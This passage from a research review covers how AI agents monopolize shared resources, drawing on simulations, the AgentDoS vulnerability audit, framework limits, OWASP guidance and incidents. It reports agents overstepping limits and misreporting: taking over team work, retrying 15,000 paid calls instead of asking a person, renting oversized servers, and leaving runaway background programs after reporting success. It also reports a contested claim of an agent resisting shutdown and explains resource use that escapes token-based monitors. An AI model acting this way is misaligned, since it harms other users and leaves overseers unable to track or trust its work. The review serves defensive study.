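When the lead has sole control, the other agents cannot take over because they have no tools for it. The researchers did not test leads with the GPT and Qwen models that took over most often, so it is unknown whether an advisory lead would reduce takeovers. A lead with sole control can also stop every agent's work, so a faulty lead would do more harm than a faulty worker.

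The merge queue shows that appointing a lead is not enough. These are the scores with one runner:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging team | 65% | 55% |
| Lead added, with no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead and agents know the priority order | 45% | 67% |
| As above, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
| No lead, agents know the priority order | 97% | 67% |
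| No lead, agents know the order and drop the last change | 83% | 95% |

Each of the last four rows comes from only four or five runs, so the gap between 97% and 83% may be chance. But the unguided lead, tested in about 20 runs, clearly did worse than no lead. The best results came when a release manager had already decided which work mattered most. In most of these cases, the group also gave up the least important change at the start. A lead can carry out the release manager's decision, but Opus 5 agents carried it out without one.

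### Shared pools that can run dry

An older line of experiments uses a resource that, unlike a token budget, grows back, so taking too much now leaves less for later. The analogy with computing is loose, since a rate limit refills regardless of how much agents used the minute before. But these experiments varied the goals or rights of a single agent, which the compute settings did not.

Most of these simulations are modeled on GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In one scenario, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the group discusses the results. The remaining fish double every month, up to 100 tons, so the group can catch 50 tons a month forever. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, kept the resource from collapsing for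 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. Nobody had told the agents to be greedy. Letting them talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%.

Piatti and colleagues then ran groups of GPT-4o agents for three months before adding a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit. The share of groups that survived fell from just over half to 33.3%, and the average agent's total catch fell from 66 tons to 35. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

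*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) changed one agent's rights instead of its goals. Four agents share a pool of $120, and each may take up to $30 each round. The remaining money then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. In two variants, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as the others, while a "king" has no limit. The table shows how often the pool survived 12 rounds, in five runs per cell.

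| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-5, the pool's survival depended on limiting the boss, who moved last. For four other models, the pool often or always collapsed although the boss had the same limit as everyone else, but one of them, o4-mini, had often failed even among equal agents. The limit was loose, since it let each agent take $30 a round when the group could safely take only $60, or $15 each. Four agents taking the full $30 would empty the pool at once, so a limit this high protects the others only if most agents stay well below it.

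GPT-4o scored 53.3% in one game and 100% in the other, so the perfect scores for equal agents are not evidence that models have learned restraint since 2024. In Borah's game, each agent also earned a quarter of whatever remained in the pool, which rewarded agents for leaving resources there. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

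*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let groups of five agents sharing a lake write rules as short programs, vote on them and live under them. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without a member starving was 52.5% without rules and 75% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share was 0% without rules and 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed expelling a member but seldom passed the proposal. In a controlled vote on one such rule, 8% of votes were in favour when a preview named the member who would be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview named nobody.

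Letting one agent enact rules without a vote raised survival in the scarce lake only to 15%, which was not a significant improvement. Starting with a reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, mostly by making expulsions unnecessary. Like the merge-queue results, these results suggest that authority alone does little to help a group that has not worked out how to cover the shortfall.

### Deadlock without a greedy agent

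A group can also stop working when every agent has taken the same modest amount. *DPBench*, whose deadlock rates of 25% to 90% appeared earlier, uses a classic puzzle in which five diners sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, each waits forever for the other fork.

Agents that chose moves at random deadlocked in 13% of runs, less often than any of the five models. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25%, but with 20 to 30 runs per model, that difference could be chance. The models deadlocked because their agents tended to make the same move at the same time. When agents acted one at a time, three models never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs, mainly because its agents kept waiting until time ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock.

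Further tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. A single round of messages before each move left its deadlock rate almost unchanged, at 87%. A paragraph of instructions telling even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first eliminated deadlock. Instructions to pause at random also eliminated it, but with random pauses the group ate less than half as often. With ten agents instead of five, the rate fell from 90% to 10%. Part of that drop comes from the definition of circular deadlock, which requires every fork to be taken at once, but the group also completed more meals.

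Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, describe the underlying problem as a symmetry trap. If *N* agents choose independently among *K* targets with the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different ones is at most

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1 - \tfrac{N-1}{K}\right)$$

For two agents and two targets this is 50%, and for five agents and five targets it is under 4%. Labels such as "leader" and "follower" did not help by themselves, because they don't specify who should take what. Asking agents to predict each other helped only partly. When agents had to choose different targets, they predicted their partner's choice correctly about 30% of the time. Yuan and colleagues had each agent work out one division of labour from the shared situation and then take the part that matched its label. In GovSim, the group's total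 gain was 400 with this method, compared with 207 when agents predicted each other.

### Crowding one option and leaving another idle

Similar agents can also create a shortage when there is enough for everyone. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. If *n* agents take a road, their trip takes 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly.

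When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips by agents running GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64 minutes. After the researchers added a warning that many drivers might see the message and switch to that road, about 96% of agents stayed on the other road and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Hardly any did, and the pattern persisted in runs extended to 100 rounds. Warning every agent in a status message that a free server is about to fill up could have the same effect on shared servers.

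The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason first reduced the average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. However, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this crowding. Groups of people given the same message and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some habitually followed the tip and others avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment did not isolate that cause. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The people had only used the road space the agents left, although their shorter times alone might suggest that they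 were monopolizing the fast road.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), by the same team, studies the problem in computing. Agents with one job each choose between two simulated servers. Server A fails and later recovers, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable. In a controlled test, agents that had no description of how A might recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions, so its capacity went unused.

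Telling agents that A had just completed a job created the opposite problem. In the final round, nine jobs remained, and A could process six and B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

$$\min(m, 6) + \min(b, 2)$$

Sending seven requests to server A and two to server B would complete eight jobs, whereas sending all nine to A completes six, with three agents rejected and B idle. Four of the five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, sent nearly every request to A. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and averaged 4.9 completed jobs. Each agent had sent one request, so none was hogging server A, although an overseer who saw the rejections might look for one that was.

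All nine agents received identical information, so they needed something to make them choose differently. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining its purpose. When the numbers within a group differed, Sol's average rose from 6.0 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.1. Haiku 5.5 did not use the numbers, but reached about 7.5 jobs under a rule that sent agents with low numbers to B and all others to A.

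Crowding does not reduce the number of jobs finished when there is enough slack. Groups of Haiku and Luna agents that all chose A still finished every job they could have finished when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was a second round before the deadline.

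## Audits and tests of agent software

Unlike the simulations in the previous section, real agent software often lacks exact rules about which agents can use which resources, or has rules with gaps that appear only after long use. Researchers look for these gaps by reading the code, overloading a running copy, or both.

Luo, Dai and colleagues combined the two methods in a testing tool called AgentDoS, described in their 2026 USENIX Security paper *Autonomy Comes with Costs*. They examined 20 open-source agent applications and found 36 new vulnerabilities in 16 of them. Fifteen have received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly reported security flaws. All 20 applications run as web services, and 17 have more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

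### How long an agent keeps a resource

AgentDoS looks for ways to use up memory and disk space. How an agent can run out of either depends on when it releases stored data. Luo and colleagues distinguish three lifetimes for this data, measured in turns and sessions. A turn is one user request and everything the agent does to answer it, and a session is one conversation, which can contain many turns. The last column of the table gives the number of places in the 20 applications' code where the tool found a possible weakness.

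| Lifetime | When the agent releases the resource | Example | Places in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | After it answers the request | A web page loaded into memory | 1,566 |
| One session | When the conversation ends | The history of the conversation | 286 |
| Never released | Only when someone deletes it | Downloaded files and logs on disk | 173 |

A per-session limit can work as designed and still fail to protect a resource that stays in use after the session ends. One popular application in the study could download files for tasks such as literature reviews. It cut off each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to about 300 megabytes, and it accepted about ten requests per session. At one file per request, a session could leave about 3 gigabytes on the disk. The request count restarted with each session but the files remained, so a 10-gigabyte disk would fill up during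 the fourth session. Halving either limit would only have delayed this until the seventh.

The count therefore has to continue for as long as the resource stays in use. Memory that the agent keeps for a whole session can fill up despite a limit per turn, and a disk that nobody cleans can fill up despite a limit per session.

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the framework in the example team starts a new session for every task, and worker D leaves a gigabyte of build files behind each time. After 40 tasks, a 40-gigabyte disk is full and worker A can't save its results, although D did nothing unusual in any one session.

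Developers keep so much data partly because an agent chooses its own next steps, so they can't predict which intermediate results it will need. Luo and colleagues found that much of the stored data was kept as records for developers instead. They studied 148 places in the five best-known applications where data survived the turn that created it. Of the places where the application never released the data, 62% stored logs and other records for developers, and 38% stored files that the agent's tools had fetched. These percentages count places in the code, not the amount of data. An agent does not need old logs for its work, but an overseer may need them to find out what D did, so moving them to a separate disk is safer than deleting them.

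### How AgentDoS tests an application

AgentDoS first analyses the source code without running it. It finds each operation that adds data to memory or writes to disk, then follows the code forward to check whether anything deletes the data at the end of the turn or the session. It discards operations that a user's request can't influence and those with a size check. The researchers checked a sample by running the applications and found that in 95.2% of cases the tool had correctly identified how long the data was kept.

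The remaining operations go through fuzzing, a method in which a program generates many inputs and watches for failures. Traditional fuzzers alter inputs at random, which rarely produces a request that an agent can act on. AgentDoS has a language model write requests in plain language, runs them, and revises the most promising ones. It ranks them partly by how close the agent came to the operation under test and partly by how much of the resource they used. If $m_{start}$ is the use before a request, $m_{peak}$ the highest use during it, $m_{end}$ the use afterwards and $m_{total}$ the machine's capacity, the resource score is

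$$R = 100 \times \frac{m_{peak} - m_{start}}{m_{total}} \quad \text{or} \quad R = 100 \times \frac{m_{end} - m_{start}}{m_{total}}$$

The tool scores resources that last one turn by their peak use and other resources by their use at the end. Suppose a request on a 4-gigabyte machine raises memory use from 1 gigabyte to 3, and use then falls to 1.2. The score is 50 if measured at the peak and 5 if measured at the end. An overseer who samples memory only between requests would see a rise of 0.2 gigabytes and miss the point when the machine had only 1 gigabyte free for other programs.

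AgentDoS sends its requests in a single session or a series of new ones, depending on the lifetime. It reports a vulnerability only if the application stops responding, and it spends at most 20 minutes on each operation. Testing each application took about six hours of processor time and $44 in model use, so most development teams could afford to repeat the test before a release.

AgentFuzz, an earlier fuzzer for agents, found only three of the 38 vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed. It missed 30 because its tests were not aimed at increasing resource use, and five because it started a new session for every request, so nothing could accumulate. Ordinary software tests that reset the application between cases also miss problems that build up over several requests.

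### What the tests found

AutoGPT had seven vulnerabilities, AgentScope six and LangFlow four. Nine applications had one each, and Quivr, Owl, Bisheng and TaskWeaver had none. All 15 CVE numbers belong to AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI. Some developers were still working on fixes when Luo and colleagues submitted their paper, so a vulnerability without a CVE number is not necessarily minor.

All 36 reports were correct, as expected from a tool that waits for the application to stop responding. Luo and colleagues give a detection rate of 94.7%, or 36 of 38 vulnerabilities, but this is probably too high because they found the other two by manually checking only 103 operations, about 5% of those the tool had not flagged. If the rest contain vulnerabilities at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 40, slightly more than it found. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the true number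 could be anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred.

One of the missed vulnerabilities involved an application that deletes its working folder after each session. A file saved outside that folder survived the cleanup. An application can therefore appear to release a resource when a session ends but keep part of it indefinitely.

The manual check also found two operations that the researchers considered impractical to exploit because they store so little at a time. Exploiting one of them would have taken more than 24 hours of continuous requests. That may deter an attacker, but agent teams sometimes work that long anyway, as Martin's 1,000 agents did when they ran for 28.7 hours.

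Even when Luo and colleagues turned off the revision of requests, AgentDoS found 16 of the 38 vulnerabilities with first drafts that simply asked the agent to use the relevant function. A worker stuck in a loop could plausibly send the same requests. The test hardware made failure easier, however, because each application ran with the minimum resources its developers required or, if they had specified none, with 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk. On a larger machine, undeleted files would still eventually fill the disk, but a single request might not exhaust the memory.

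In one case, the application kept every request and tool result in memory until the session ended but, by default, sent none of this history to the model. Because the prompts stayed short, the model's maximum input length did not limit how much history accumulated. Unlike the retained results in *Persistent Billable State*, this history did not raise the bill, so an overseer who watched only tokens and spending would have seen nothing unusual before the application failed.

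The study does not cover processor time, tokens or tool quotas. Luo and colleagues argue that overloading the model is unlikely to affect an agent's other users, because agents usually rely on outside providers that isolate their customers from one another. An operator who runs a model server for several agents can't count on that isolation. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, agents under attack roughly halved the speed of other work on the same GPUs.

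### Blame and repairs

When a disk fills up, the wrong agent can be blamed. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who fills storage almost to its limit and then stops. The next ordinary user exceeds the limit, and the maintainer finds that user's request at the time of the failure. In the example team, D could fill 9.9 of 10 gigabytes and go idle. When A then tries to save 200 megabytes, the error appears in A's record. A log of recent actions points to A, so a human can avoid this mistake only with a list of how much storage each agent still holds.

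AutoGPT's developers fixed one of the vulnerabilities with three measures. The software now limits each download to 100 megabytes and each execution's folder to 1 gigabyte, and it deletes the folder when the task ends. Ten simultaneous executions could still fill a 10-gigabyte disk without exceeding these limits, so the machine also needs a check on total disk use.

Luo and colleagues suggest monitoring total use and suspending storage when it looks abnormal. Suspending storage for everyone protects the disk but also stops A, so the suspension should apply first to the agent that holds the most. They also suggest removing duplicates. One application loaded the same web page into memory as many times as a request specified, and storing a single copy would not have harmed honest users. Size limits can hinder honest users, because an agent that reviews literature may need more papers than the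 limit allows.

### Safeguards in public tool servers

A tool server can refuse excessive calls even when the agent's own software sets no limits on them. To find out how many servers do this, Zhang and colleagues, whose attack experiments in *Persistent Billable State* appeared earlier, searched public code repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects to them.

The researchers collected code from 3,830 repositories, but only part of each one's code, often a single file. A keyword search, followed by manual review of every match, found a working safeguard in 71 repositories (1.9%). The researchers then picked 100 repositories at random and examined all the code in the 95 that were still public. They found safeguards in 17 of these (17.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 26.8%), including 16 that the earlier search had missed. The smaller sample is therefore much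 better evidence of how common safeguards are.

| Kind of safeguard | Repositories, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Cap on the size of the input or context | 5 |
| Rate limit | 7 |
| Cap on steps, turns or repeated calls | 9 |
| Cap on spending | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 17 because some repositories had several kinds, though none had all four. The categories differ slightly from the four limits in the researchers' defence, which monitors how fast a prompt grows and has no rate limit.

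A keyword search alone would have overstated how common spending caps are. Nine repositories contained text that looked like a spending cap, but in eight of them it was something else. Two of the researchers judged every match independently and then settled their disagreements, so the manual counts are fairly trustworthy.

Reading source code misses limits that operators set when they install the software. A company may restrict calls through a gateway in front of a tool server, or run the server in a container with a fixed amount of memory, and neither limit would appear in the repository. The audit could also overlook a safeguard whose code contains none of the expected words. The share of running servers with some protection may therefore be higher than 17.9%.

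However, a limit in the code does not necessarily protect agents from each other. If it counts all agents' calls together, as the outside database's limit does in the example team, D can still use up the whole allowance. The audit did not record whose calls the seven rate limits counted.

The low number of rate limits is a more serious finding than the almost complete absence of spending caps. A tool server usually can't see what its answers cost the client in model use, so spending caps belong in the application that runs the agent. But when several independent applications use one tool server, the server is often the only place where anyone can count all their calls.

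The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 also leaves the conversation history to the application. Zhang and colleagues explain that MCP recommends that clients check structured results against the tool's declared format, but that a very long result can pass.

### Limits in orchestration frameworks

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight products for building agents: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK, Amazon Bedrock, LlamaIndex and smolagents. All eight could limit the number of iterations and set a timeout. Seven had built-in token limits, and LangGraph had partial support for them. LangGraph, CrewAI, Bedrock and smolagents had built-in rate limiting, and the other four had partial support.

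According to Ye and Tan, none of the eight frameworks they compared had a cost budget or a rule that kept the budgets of sub-agents within the budget of the agent that started them. Ye and Tan made the comparison to introduce their own framework, which has both features, so they had a reason to stress what the others lacked. They recorded whether each feature existed, but not whether it is on by default or whether it covers one agent, one run or everything that a root agent starts.

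OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its Agents SDK, defines a turn as one pass through the agent's loop, which is much less than a turn in the study of AgentDoS. If a run exceeds the maximum number of turns, the software stops with an error. Tessl's *Core agents*, a copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0, gives a default maximum of ten, which the program that starts the run can change. When an agent hands its task to another, the same loop continues, so the two agents share one count.

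LangGraph represents an agent system as a graph of steps and has a default recursion limit. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* notes that complex graphs may reach this limit in normal use, in which case developers can raise it for a particular run. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked LangChain's user forum what the limit counts. A reply based on the source code explained that the limit belongs to the graph, not the agent, and counts supersteps. A superstep is one round in which the graph runs every step that is ready, possibly several at once.

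| | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes, ten turns in version 0.6.0 | Yes |
| What it counts | Passes through the loop | Rounds of the graph |
| What it covers | One run, including handoffs | One run of the graph |
| Who can change it | The program that starts the run | The program that starts the run |

Both limits stop a simple endless loop, but neither firmly caps how much an agent uses. In LangGraph, ten workers running at the same time can take up one superstep, the same as a single worker. In the Agents SDK, the size of each turn matters more than the number of turns. By the formula for retained tool results, ten calls use 65,000 input tokens in total if the starting prompt has 2,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000. If each result has 20,000 tokens instead, the total is 920,000, still within ten turns.

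Delegation weakens a limit per run much further. Suppose every run may take *L* turns, an agent can start *k* sub-agents per turn, and each sub-agent gets a separate run with the same limit. With *d* levels of sub-agents, the whole tree can take

$$L\sum_{i=0}^{d}(kL)^i$$

turns. For ten turns and three sub-agents per turn, that is 10 without delegation, 310 with one level and 9,310 with two. Every run stays within its limit. And if D writes the code that starts a sub-agent, D also chooses that sub-agent's limit.

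A spending cap for the whole organization would eventually stop such a tree. Ye and Tan mention management platforms that track budgets, send alerts and limit request rates at that level. But once D has spent the money, the cap also stops A, just as the prepaid account does in the example team.

A timeout on D's build protects A only if it also ends the build on the shared machine. If a framework stops waiting after 60 seconds but the build keeps running, D can move on while A's tests remain slow.

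An agent that reaches a limit can also lose its work. nirgi wanted to stop an agent shortly before the limit because, as far as nirgi could tell, LangGraph's error discards the partial answer. An operator who has lost several hours of work this way has an incentive to raise the limit so high that it no longer protects anyone. Saving partial results regularly would make a low limit easier to accept.

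### What OWASP recommends

Developers who want a list of safeguards often turn to OWASP, a nonprofit organization that publishes security guidance. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models put excessive resource use in tenth place. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers denial of service, denial of wallet and the copying of a model through its answers. Several of its 15 recommendations, such as watermarking, concern only copying. The ones that bear most on shared agent systems are these:

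- Limit how many requests a single source can make in a given period.
- Prevent any single user or request from taking too much of the system's resources.
- Set timeouts for expensive operations.
- Limit the number of actions in the queue and the total number of actions.
- Keep part of the service working under heavy load instead of letting all of it fail.

The advice is sound but leaves readers to decide whether to treat an account, an agent, or a root agent with all its sub-agents as a single source, which is the hardest choice. In all six of the entry's example scenarios, an attacker overloads or copies a model, and none involves an agent taking resources that another agent on its team needs.

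OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026. The security company Invicti's article *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that unbounded consumption rose to sixth place. In the new entry, OWASP stresses that an attacker can cause expensive computation at almost no cost, especially with reasoning models and chains of tools. Counting requests is therefore no longer enough, and OWASP calls for token-based controls, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when its behaviour crosses a threshold. A summary by another security firm, Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, recommends that these circuit breakers limit recursion depth, loops, and fan-out (the number of branches an agent starts).

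Limits on depth and fan-out directly address the delegation problem. With at most one level of sub-agents and 20 sub-agents in total, the tree in the earlier calculation could take 210 turns instead of 9,310. The new emphasis on cost helps less with delay, because a spending cap is not triggered when D crowds out the others without raising the team's bill.

The rise from tenth to sixth is weak evidence that such problems have become more common. According to Invicti, three quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners and one quarter from incident data. The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data, so the new method may account for part of any change in rank.

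### Testing how long other agents wait

None of the audits and tests in this section measured how much one agent delays others. AgentDoS checked whether an application still responded, the MCP audit counted safeguards in code, and the framework comparison listed features. An application that stops responding fails all its users, but many monopolization problems are milder, and these methods would miss them.

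Fault injection is better suited to the question. Testers deliberately cause a fault, such as a crash or a late reply, and observe how the rest of the system responds. Some of the earlier experiments did this in effect. Bali et al. and Sheng et al. both measured how long ordinary clients waited while another client flooded a model server, which is the most direct measure of the harm. The experiments in *CORBA* and *Beyond Max Tokens* also measured harm to others, but not how long any one of them waited.

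The two tests that timed individual clients covered only model servers, not locks, disks or tool quotas, where an orchestration framework has more influence. A test of the example team could cover the other resources by running A's task alone, then repeating it while D holds a lock, leaves the disk almost full or uses up the database allowance. The test would measure A's slowdown under each fault and count the runs in which A failed to finish. Each condition would need many runs, because a tester who made a single comparison could mistake the ordinary variation between runs, which *AgentCgroup* documented, for harm from D.

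## Reported incidents

Published reports of agents that overused resources usually state what the agent's owner paid. Few record whether anyone else had to wait or lost access, although this distinguishes monopolization from waste. The table lists losses to the owner and losses to others separately.

| Case | Loss to the agent's owner | Documented harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent in a loop | About $50,000 | Disrupted live transactions |
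| Two research agents in a loop | Up to $47,000 | None |
| Agent renting servers to scan a network | $6,531, later cut to $1,894 | None measured |
| Two test agents answering each other | At most a modest number of tokens | None |
| Test agents receiving large emails | Mail server stopped working | None |

### The accounting agent

An unnamed global financial company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The agent could read and change the company's internal billing databases. The primary source is Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report based on field observations by Google's security staff. Pogorelec (2026) covered the incident in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retold it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

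In one incident, which involved no attacker, an agent encountered a corrupted null (an entry with no value), and the formatting tool it called for that record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to paid services, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

These figures imply at least 250 calls a minute, at an average of about $3.30 each. The average call cost nearly as much as the most expensive session in *Persistent Billable State*. The calls probably had very long inputs or went to services more expensive than an ordinary language model.

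Churchill doesn't explain how the loop disrupted the transactions. The agent may have overloaded the billing databases or locked records that other programs needed, either of which would be resource monopolization. It may instead have written wrong values into live records, which would be a different problem. A cap on calls per minute would help against overload but not against a single bad write. Churchill stresses the agent's write access and recommends that such an agent only propose corrections, to be applied by a person or after a second check.

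Churchill also argues that adversarial testing would not have caught the fault, because nobody attacked the agent. That is true of tests that only imitate attackers, but testers can also inject faults. A tester could have given the agent a damaged record, made the formatting tool fail and counted the calls.

The case is the best evidence here of harm to others during real use, but it is limited. Outsiders can't check it without knowing the company, and Churchill's account doesn't say how many transactions were affected, how long the disruption lasted or what stopped the agent. An outage in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents made a shared package service unavailable to its users, is also doubtful evidence because it followed a compromise and so may not have been a case of resource exhaustion.

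### The eleven-day conversation

In the most widely repeated story, two agents talked to each other for eleven days at a cost of $47,000. The story comes from a first-person article on Medium, which *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes to an engineer named Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies the company as GetOnStack, which was by then developing a platform for running such agents. The story helps promote that product, which doesn't make it false but is a reason to check the numbers.

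The system consisted of four agents that did market research, exchanged messages directly and charged their model use to the company. Two of them began sending requests to each other in a loop, and the team eventually shut the system down. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, a later analysis, attributes the loss to the lack of a step limit, a per-conversation budget or a coordinator to decide when the work was finished.

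The loop probably didn't cost the full $47,000. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's repost of the first-person account, gives a bill of $127 for the first week and $18,400 for the fourth. ZenML also gives $47,000 as the total for four weeks, which leaves about $28,500 for the second and third. If the bill rose every week, the third week cost less than $18,400, so the second cost more than $10,000. But an eleven-day loop that ended with the fourth week would have begun in the third, so either at least $10,000 would have had some other cause or one of the published figures is wrong.

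Later retellings also added details. The Medium article mentioned four agents without giving their roles, which the news site Tech Startups added in November 2025. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for agents, describes an "Analyzer" and a "Verifier" sending work back and forth, and dates the loop itself to November 2025, the month of the Tech Startups article. Kelly's figure of 264 hours is eleven days converted to hours, not a more precise measurement.

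The accounts differ on how the team discovered the problem. In one, the team learned of it from the monthly invoice, after the dashboard had looked normal throughout. In two others, the team saw the cost on a dashboard. All of the accounts depend on the same original article, so the retellings don't make it more reliable. The loss they describe is the team's own money. If other teams had shared the account or rate limit, the loop could have cut them off, but this harm is hypothetical.

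In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user of Google's developer forum reports losing a smaller amount when a research agent ran for 92 hours after an internal error and processed more than 26 million input tokens. The user had set a spending cap, but it took effect after about four days instead of the expected ten minutes. After a partial refund, the user had still lost about €26, including credit already spent, and again nobody else lost anything.

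### Servers for scanning a hobby network

In May 2026, an agent set out to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. It rented servers through its operator's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that the agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second and chose five servers with 48 processors and 192 gigabytes of memory each. A small rented server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the scan.

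Repeated setup attempts added more to the bill than the choice of servers did. Each time the setup failed, the agent resubmitted the same template, which created more servers and more load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers. Within about 24 hours the bill reached $6,531.30. The operator then noticed the charges, shut the agent down and asked the DN42 community for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. A retry loop had again made a small failure much worse, but this time each retry left behind servers and load balancers that continued to incur charges.

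The primary account is Lan Tian's blog post of 13 May 2026, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. Cross wrongly calls Lan Tian the operator. Lan Tian was an observer, as the title suggests, and part of the post tries to work out what the operator intended. Cross attributes the explanation of the bill to the operator, so this error makes that explanation less reliable.

Members of the DN42 community also contributed to the waste. Lan Tian describes how they misled the agent and tried to run up its charges for outgoing traffic. They had it calculate how long it would take to scan enormous address ranges, and they invented procedures for it to follow. In effect, they were attempting a denial-of-wallet attack on the operator in response to a scan they did not want. The available figures don't separate the cost of these tricks from the cost of the agent's retries.

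Cross writes that excessive scanning traffic reached DN42 but gives no measurement of it. The agent took up volunteers' time by opening issues and proposing changes in the network's registry, and by joining the chat channels to collect requests from people who did not want to be scanned. An agent can submit issues and changes much faster than a few volunteers can read them, though nobody measured whether other members' submissions had to wait.

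Cross also says that the agent resisted shutdown. The evidence is that it kept working while community members tried to distract it. They had no authority over the agent, and it stopped when its operator shut it down.

Budget alerts would have been too slow to prevent most of the bill. InfoQ (2026) notes that budget-based controls act when charges appear, whereas an alert on the command that launches a server triggers when the agent runs it. It recommends a separate cloud account for each agent workload, with a rule that blocks large servers. Separate accounts would also keep one agent's mistakes from affecting other projects.

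### Loops and a blocked mail server in a live test

The best-documented cases come from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Each agent ran on either Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The makers of OpenClaw, the agents' software, recommend far more restrictions than these agents had and do not intend the software for several users who may not trust one another.

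The looping experiment followed a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then made four attempts to produce a real loop:

- An agent that had to watch its files until nothing changed stopped sensibly after about three minutes.
- An agent that had to update a file and also watch it for changes started two background programs with no end condition and reported success. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly predicted wasted resources but left both programs running.
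- Two agents compared notes for about six minutes. One mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, then worked out the mistake and ended the exchange.
- Two agents with instructions to answer each other's messages kept going and began designing a way to coordinate.

In the first published version, the conversation in the last attempt lasted at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and ended only when the owner intervened. In the revised version, it lasted about an hour and the agents themselves stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. Citations of the first version therefore give the wrong duration and ending. Even if the agents had used all 60,000 tokens in one hour, they would have averaged 1,000 a minute, or 1% of the example team's rate limit, which would hardly have slowed anyone else.

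The background programs are more worrying for a shared machine. A limit on the agent's turns would not stop them, because they run outside the agent's loop. An overseer who saw that the agent had finished its task might not think to look for them.

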